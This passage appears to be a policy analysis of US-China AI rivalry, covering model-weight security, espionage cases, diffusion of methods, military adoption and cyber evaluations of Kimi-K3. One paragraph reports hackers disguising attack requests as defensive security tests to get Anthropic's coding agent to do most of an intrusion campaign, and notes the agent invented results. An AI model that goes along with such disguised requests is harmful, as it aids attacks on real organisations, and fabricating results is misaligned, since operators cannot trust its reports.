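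Most of this is weak evidence about the order. Z.ai could not have built a model overnight, so the shutdown gave it only publicity. The projects in Singapore and the Emirates had already chosen Alibaba's models in 2025. Chinese models also gained users on OpenRouter before June, probably because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. Epoch calls such figures somewhat misleading, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

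Stronger support for the case comes from allied governments, which learned that they could not count on access to a US model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Europe built the Galileo navigation system, and China built BeiDou, partly because they did not want to depend on a signal that Washington could withdraw.

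Few allies could do the same with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for leading models, and that the cost of the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They think most countries can realistically run models on their own computers, keep an open-weight model in reserve and negotiate guarantees of access, but cannot train a leading model themselves. The reserve model would often be Chinese. An ally could run it without sending data to China, but would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

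Vetted access is a compromise between selling a model to everyone and banning foreigners. Anthropic had used it for Mythos from the start, so that companies could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. A developer that knows each of its few users can also spot distillation more easily. The weakness in June was the choice of users, because the government approved only American organisations on 26 June and Lutnick could change the list at any time. Leaders at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would admit some allies, but Chatham House expects it to deepen other countries' fear of exclusion.

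For a model with unusual hacking skills, vetting users is still better than banning foreigners, provided that allies can get access and know the conditions for keeping it. A ban shuts out a French hospital as well as a Russian intelligence service, and the intelligence service is better able to evade it by using a false identity.

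## Keeping model weights and AI research secret

An intelligence service that steals a model's weights can run the model on its own chips, without an account or the developer's filters, and nobody can cut off its access. Besides weights, an AI company can try to hide its training methods and the fact that it has achieved a certain result.

| Secret | Size | Who has to know it | What a rival still needs |
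|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A terabyte or more | Almost nobody has to read the file itself | Chips to run the model |
| Training method | From a few lines to thousands of pages | Many researchers and engineers | Chips, data and a new training run |
| That a result is possible | One sentence | Everyone, once the company announces it | A method, and then all of the above |

### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

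The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights. It concluded that weights are the most valuable thing to steal from an AI company and one of the easier things to guard. They are valuable because they contain the results of the data, methods and computing power used in training. RAND cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run.

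Weights are easier to guard because the file is so large. Copying a file of size S at a rate r takes

t = S ÷ r.

A company that limits how fast data can leave its network has more time to notice a theft of model weights. Copying out the 1.4 terabytes of a compressed Kimi-K3 would take 16 days at one megabyte a second and 23 minutes at a gigabyte a second. But a ten-page description of a training method would get out in a fraction of a second at either speed, and an engineer could also remember its contents. Many employees need to know the methods to do their jobs, whereas most people who use the weights can do so through software that prevents them from copying the file.

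### RAND's security levels

RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. Level 2 mostly means applying standard good practice everywhere and does not cover threats from a company's own employees. The higher levels protect against stronger attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 | Software that makes weights hard to copy |
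| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | Limits built into hardware on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are informed guesses about what would work, since RAND's experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

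In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protection for some of its models under its own ASL-3 security tier. Its February 2026 risk report said the tier was meant to stop most attackers outside governments, but explicitly excluded states that target the company specifically and insiders with access to the systems that process weights. Its measures included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough against advanced state hackers and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

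In December the Financial Times reported security assessments that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's level 3. It cited two unnamed people, but their account fits what Anthropic had already admitted. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, also told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. By then Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, and had moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though that is hard to interpret without knowing how many remain.

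The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, as the Israeli news site ynet points out. That is only mildly reassuring, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason not to release it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, thinks China may well have very good models that it keeps private, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Yet a security official at one AI company was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own, Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024). Harris and his brother also heard of one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, which does not specify what they took.

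The route model gives a rough estimate of how much time better security would gain. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies are eight or nine months behind if unreleased American models are counted. If spies could deliver a model's weights one month after its completion, stopping them would add seven or eight months to the American lead in that model. The gain would be larger against a state or criminal group that could not train such a model at all. Thieves would also need to learn little to use stolen weights, so they would have less trouble than the Soviet Union had with Western factories. They would still need chips, and would have to steal again when the next model came out.

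### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved methods and hardware designs, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. In the later indictment, prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

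While working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote in one document that it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That was optimistic, because a start-up with chip designs still needs a factory that can make the chips, and American export rules restrict access to those factories too.

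In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). On 20 August the judge overturned the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess,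 *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Noshir Gowadia, who helped China with stealth technology, was sentenced to 32 years in prison. Someone who steals commercial AI secrets evidently risks much less than someone who sells military ones, at least if prosecutors cannot prove a link to a foreign government. Ding's case also shows a gap in rules based on nationality. He had become a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, so the deemed-export rules would have treated him like a citizen by the time he began copying files.

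### How quickly methods spread without theft

A rival can often work out a method after seeing that it succeeds. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put much more effort into it.

| Capability | First shown | Matched, at least in part | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes | Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 | A small academic team | Within 7 months |
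| Long written reasoning | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Finding security bugs | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A Z.ai model, June 2026 | About 2 months |

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error and gets rewards for success. It also said that o1 did better when given longer to reason. But it withheld the details of the training and hid most of the model's reasoning from users.

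DeepSeek already had a suitable method, called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, software gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, and the method then calculates a score,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two answers out of eight are right and each earns a reward of 1, the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. DeepSeek had published this method before o1 came out. It also had a strong model to start from, chips, and many mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check. It could learn from OpenAI's announcement mainly that this kind of training worked well on a large scale. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

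The third case is weaker evidence that methods spread. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that the Z.ai model matched the latest American ones at finding bugs but lagged at other tasks. Z.ai had probably started working towards this before it saw its rival's results, because two months is very little time to plan, train and release a model. Finding a bug is also easier than exploiting one, and in July Kimi-K3 was still well behind the best closed models at exploiting bugs.

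A list like this includes only methods that someone has managed to reproduce, so it makes ideas seem to spread faster than they do. Epoch also doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a company that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) still use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they have a lot to work out for themselves. The leaders can also copy from these companies, especially when the companies publish their models.

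After DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the model made export controls on chips more important. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the argument is reasonable. If a rival can work out a method within a few months of its announcement, the leader has more to gain from withholding the chips needed to use that method.

### Researchers who change employer or country

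Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Moves between countries have so far mostly favoured America. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the research group MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. Pay is one attraction. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the difference is roughly twofold.

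A ban on foreign nationals would put this advantage at risk. Foreign-born employees reportedly make up as much as 70% of a laboratory's technical staff. Even if half of the foreign-born employees at such a laboratory had become citizens or permanent residents, a ban like the one in June 2026 would shut out 35% of its technical staff. Requiring security clearances would shut out more, because permanent residents are generally not eligible. Some of the people excluded might take their knowledge of American methods to a rival.

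Companies can reduce the risk from insiders with much smaller drawbacks by limiting who can copy the weights, regardless of nationality. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut its list of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

### Proposals to classify AI research

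Some people want the government to protect AI research as it protects weapons research. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that it should treat the leading laboratories as strategic national assets. Arnold has written at length about the harm excessive government secrecy does, but thinks China could reach human-level AI first by stealing American research. Secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months, so he wants work on them to start now.

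The best argument for government involvement is that companies cannot stop a determined state alone. Intelligence agencies know more than companies about how foreign spies operate, and RAND's level 5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information. Competition also discourages any one company from slowing down to improve its security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the government should require the companies to do a lot more.

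Moving the research into a government project would not immediately make it secure. The Gladstone AI report described by TIME took no position on a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but warned that weaknesses in existing data centres could doom one from the start. It claimed that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Many of the replacement parts come mostly or entirely from China.

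Classification would also require a new law or much more government control over AI companies, because the 2009 executive order does not cover privately funded discoveries. Congress could make AI research secret automatically, as it did with nuclear weapons data, but a rule that broad would cover much ordinary software research. Gross's study of wartime patents suggests that secrecy would also slow inventors who could have built on the work. The Corson panel's test allowed restrictions only if no country had the technology except the United States and friendly countries that guarded it carefully. General AI methods would probably fail that test because China already has much of the technology.

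The most serious drawback of secrecy is that fewer outsiders can scrutinize the models. Anthropic's risk report lists outside research and user complaints among the ways the company learns that a model is behaving strangely. A classified model would have far fewer users, and researchers without clearances could not examine it. Anthropic already sells versions of Claude for use on classified networks, and in February 2026 it wrote that it did not monitor how customers used them. Cleared inspectors could provide some of the missing scrutiny, but other scientists could not check their findings. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

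Secret programmes would also make it harder for governments to agree on limits. Barnett points out that a state might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its classified AI programmes, leaving rivals no way to check that it was keeping an agreement. Rivals might still notice that the programmes existed, because few researchers can advance the leading models and recruiting them quietly would be hard. Georgii Flerov similarly guessed that there was an American bomb project because physicists had stopped publishing.

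These costs come mainly from keeping research secret, and much less from protecting weights. The government could require companies to reach RAND's level 4, and help them do it, while leaving most methods and all safety research open. RAND expects level 4 to require significant sacrifices in productivity, so this would still slow the companies down. But it would concentrate secrecy on the weights, which are the easiest to guard and the most useful to a thief.

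### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, describe their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The statement still contains useful information for a rival. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in faulty software, and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. This suggests that they affect the older systems those standards are meant to replace, many of which rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of related problems. A rival also learns that two companies succeeded separately, so the result was probably not a fluke.

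This could be enough to make a search worthwhile. If a rival thinks a search has a probability p of success, and success would be worth V, the search makes sense when its cost C satisfies

C < p × V.

Suppose the search costs 10 units and success would be worth 200. At a 2% chance of success the expected gain is 4, so a sensible rival would not search. If the announcement raises the rival's estimate to 30%, the expected gain is 60. The rival then has a good reason to look for a method, even though the announcement revealed nothing about how to do it.

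The companies could hardly have kept their discoveries secret, because people will not rush to replace their encryption without being told why. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the change. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but they appear to be continuing. Their statement quotes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two separate discoveries support this, although both companies have far more computing power than most rivals.

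Secrecy about the method may give some users enough time to protect themselves. If Chinese models match the unreleased American ones eight or nine months after the statement, that will be in August or September 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of that year. But the forecast is uncertain, and the date would be earlier if the companies made the discoveries well before they announced them, which may be one reason they withheld the timing. Many other organisations will take longer to switch. Switching also won't protect messages that foreign intelligence services have already collected in the hope of reading them later. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes this practice.

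A rival might not need to discover the method itself, because it could steal one of the unreleased models and use it to look for the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened security around their most capable models, but the assessments reported that same week rated both companies' security at or below the level meant to stop criminals.

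## Whether a lead in AI becomes a military lead

An armed force gains nothing from a better AI model until its units use it. Premise 6, that a technical lead becomes a military one, therefore depends on how quickly each side's armed forces adopt what its companies build. Two theories explain why the country that invents a technology is often not the one that gains most from it.

### Adopting an invention and spreading it

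Michael Horowitz's theory of military innovation stresses the money and organisational change that innovations require. He applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). His main historical case is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was also the world's best navy at using battleships, and it valued carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, transformed naval warfare by using carriers as floating airfields that could strike on their own.

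By this reasoning, AI spreads fastest where it doesn't threaten anyone's career. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, didn't disrupt any high-status jobs. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, might have disrupted some, and the US military did not fund its production.

A lead in models can therefore grow or shrink before it reaches the armed forces. If L is the technological lead and a is the time each side takes to put a new technology into service,

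military lead = L + a(rival) − a(leader).

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead but takes 24 months to adopt a model, while the rival takes 12. The rival then has a working system five months before the leader.

The second theory comes from Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread through whole economies. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply it to "general-purpose technologies" such as electricity, which keep improving, have many uses and work best alongside other inventions. They argue that the military gains from such a technology arrive late and come from many small uses as well as from more productive factories. The countries that gain most have a broad civilian industry where their armed forces can find engineers and suppliers.

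Electricity is their historical case. In 1904 Russian forces jammed Japanese radio signals, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. But Russia had a weak electrical industry, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Britain put electricity to much wider military use. By 1914 about half of its battle fleet could fire a ship's guns together from one central position. Even a country with a strong electrical industry could be slow to adopt military uses of electricity. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Horowitz describes this kind of obstacle.

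The two theories differ on how easily a country that is behind can catch up. Horowitz thought that AI developed for commercial use might spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, though he also described a future in which the cost of computing power keeps the best AI in the richest countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is not enough to spread its use through an army, just as buying one dynamo does not electrify an army. Chinese models trail American ones by only six or seven months, which fits Horowitz's first scenario, but a country with a good model still has most of the work of adopting AI throughout its armed forces ahead of it.

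If Horowitz is right, the main obstacle lies inside the armed forces, and export controls cannot affect it. If Ding is right, chip controls could matter a great deal by slowing the use of AI across China's economy, but the military effect might take decades to appear. In a 2024 book, Ding judged that the United States was better placed than China to train the broad workforce that AI needs. But Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and robots.

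### How much computing power military uses need

To run a trained model, a user first needs enough memory to hold the weights:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

The table applies this to models of different sizes. The first row illustrates a common image-recognition network, which has tens of millions of weights. The other rows apply if the user has compressed the model to four bits per weight.

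| Military use | Example | Memory for one copy | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets, guiding a drone | Network with 50 million weights, at 8 bits | 0.05 GB | A small chip on the drone |
| Translating and sorting documents | Alibaba's Qwen-32B | 16 GB | A good gaming graphics card |
| Answering analysts' questions | DeepSeek-70B | 35 GB | One H100 |
| Hacking, complex planning | Kimi-K3 | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |

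These are minimum figures. Serving many users at once takes more chips, and so does an intelligence agency's daily flood of intercepted messages.

Limits on advanced chips barely affect the first row. Horowitz points out that a remotely piloted armed drone and one that flies itself can look identical, because the difference is software. The second row is also hard to control, since Chinese companies have legally bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Controls have the best chance of affecting the last row. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that almost all the chips suited to running Kimi-K3 are American designs.

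### What the Chinese military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its tenders, partly to attract companies from outside the arms industry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Others were for software to help officers make decisions, which the PLA hopes will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the projects was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments.

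The PLA also wants Chinese companies' language models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, command groups of uncrewed vehicles, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda. Reuters counted about a dozen PLA-linked tenders that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025 (cited in Taiwan News, 2025).

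Procurement tenders show that many Chinese military units want American chips, although Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that the Chinese military can't rely on them and does not need them. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a particular model of chip. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s for research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. That is far more than it needed just to run the two models, so it may have planned to retrain them.

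| Nvidia chip | Procurement records |
|---|---|
| A100 | 177 |
| A800 | 70 |
| H100 | 58 |
| H800 | 17 |

The A100 figure may include purchases from before October 2022, when the United States restricted the chip. The H100 records are better evidence of evasion, because the restrictions covered that chip almost from the day it went on sale. Some buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers. One cyber unit required its servers to run a well-known password-cracking program. Others rented processing time from Chinese companies, which involves no shipment that customs could stop.

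A tender does not prove that the buyer received the goods, let alone built a working weapon with them. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and tenders in 2025 but could not establish whether all the products they described had been built, the Taipei Times reported. Some of the buyers are also not combat units. In one tender Reuters found, the air force's medical university asked for eight H200 chips. But public records leave out classified purchases, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses.

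WireScreen found that the controls led to failed tenders, shortages and higher costs, but did not cut off the supply. The small size of the orders helps to explain why. The largest contract it documented, for a cluster of 474 servers, was worth about $55 million. Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, more than 80 times as much. Even if controls leave Chinese AI companies badly short of chips, there can still be enough for a military customer who wants a few thousand and will pay the black-market price.

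Chip controls may hurt the PLA more by slowing the development of the models it uses than by keeping Nvidia chips from it. McFaul and Bresnick argue that China's best models come from commercial laboratories, so slowing those laboratories also slows the military. This is the better argument for the controls, but they can delay the military by no more than they delay the laboratories.

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024 and that the PLA has ways to bring commercial advances into its systems, but that it is still working out its doctrine for AI warfare. The American military is also at an early stage. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to millions of its staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Users gave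 it mixed reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

### Kimi-K3 as a test of the gap

Outsiders can measure the gap between American and Chinese models better in hacking than in any other military skill. The table gives the results of the joint British and American test of Kimi-K3 in July 2026, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 41 browser flaws are in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. A model earns partial credit for the early stages of an attack, such as triggering the faulty code.

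| | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that led to running the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | – | About 20 of 41 |
| Score with credit for earlier stages | 32% | 24% | – |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 | – | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi-K3 failed all 41 attempts, but its true success rate could be above zero. A model with a 7% chance on each task would fail all 41 about one time in 20 (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). Even 7% would be far below the closed models' rate of nearly 50%.

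The simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, shows a smaller practical gap. An attacker who runs Kimi-K3 ten times has a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of completing the attack at least once, about the same as one attempt with the best closed model. Repetition is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the British institute, puts a full-length attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. However, the calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that nobody notices the failures. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real target might shut the attacker out after the first try.

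AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, based partly on tests of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. That model matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated network. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. McGuire interprets the joint test as placing Kimi-K3 about six months behind. But AISI warns that its comparison gives little indication of whether open models will soon match the much larger jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

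A rival can also attack with the leader's own model, in which case the gap between their models doesn't protect the targets. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers passed off their requests as defensive security tests and left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to Anthropic's coding agent. They broke into only a few of their targets, and had to check the agent's work because it sometimes invented results.

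### A lead of months and weapons that take decades

The F-22 took about twenty years to develop, and a seven-month lead in AI is about 3% of that time. Most of the work on a fighter is building, testing and training, which would still be necessary with a better AI model. Even if AI shortened the design stage, a rival could start using an equally good model long before the leader's first aircraft entered service. For ships and aircraft, a lead of months matters little unless the leader maintains it for many years.

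Software is different, because an armed force can replace a drone's guidance program or a hacking tool in weeks. A seven-month lead could therefore be a military advantage throughout a short war, if the leader's units receive each new version promptly.

Some people think that a short lead could decide much more. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI and use it to achieve military superiority. The argument for a decisive lead usually rests on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose that the leader's models reach a level at which they make its research s times faster, and that the rival reaches the same level L months later. By then the leader has made

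s × L

months of progress at the old pace. With a seven-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, that is 70 months, or nearly six years. The rival is still only seven months behind on the calendar, and if it gets the same speed-up it will reach the leader's current level seven months later. But for those seven months it faces an opponent with technology that would once have been six years ahead.

The speed-up has to be large to decide a conflict. With a speed-up of s = 2, the leader gains only 14 months of progress. Research also needs chips for experiments, and the supply of chips does not grow as quickly as the number of ideas. That limit affects both countries but favours the United States. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and the race to human-level AI were all that mattered.

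The rival must also be unable to copy the results. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether rivals will imitate breakthroughs quickly or whether catching up will become slower and more expensive. Theft is a greater danger than imitation. A spy who stole the leader's newest weights at the end of the seven months would give the rival six years of progress, and security at the leading companies is not yet good enough to rule that out.

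Finally, the leader has to turn the new knowledge into military power before the rival catches up. It could do this fastest where nothing has to be manufactured. AI research can produce something of obvious value to an intelligence service with no new hardware, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026. Six years of progress in aircraft design would be worth much less within seven months. And a rival with nuclear missiles could still threaten to use them, unless the leader had found a reliable way to stop them and was willing to risk its cities on it working.

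The argument is therefore strongest for codebreaking and cyberattacks, and weakest for conquering or disarming another nuclear power. It also makes preventing theft more urgent than a steady seven-month lead would suggest, because each month of that lead would contain far more progress to steal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A country that leads in AI can also lose the use of its own technology. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified American government networks, and it had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to the company's court filing, as summarised in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA), the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and demanded that September that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude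 for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Three months later the Commerce Department judged Anthropic's newest models too dangerous for any foreigner to access.

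Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case covers sabotage by an adversary, and that the judge found it did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work.

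The ruling lets the Pentagon keep its ban but does not apply to the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

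How much the American military has lost depends on how good its alternatives are. GPT-5.5 made about as large a jump in hacking skill as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was not the only American company with such a model. But replacing software on classified networks takes time, which lengthens the leader's adoption time in the formula above. Anthropic's refusal of two uses provoked the ban, but the Pentagon also gave up Claude for translation, programming, intelligence analysis and every other use Anthropic had allowed.
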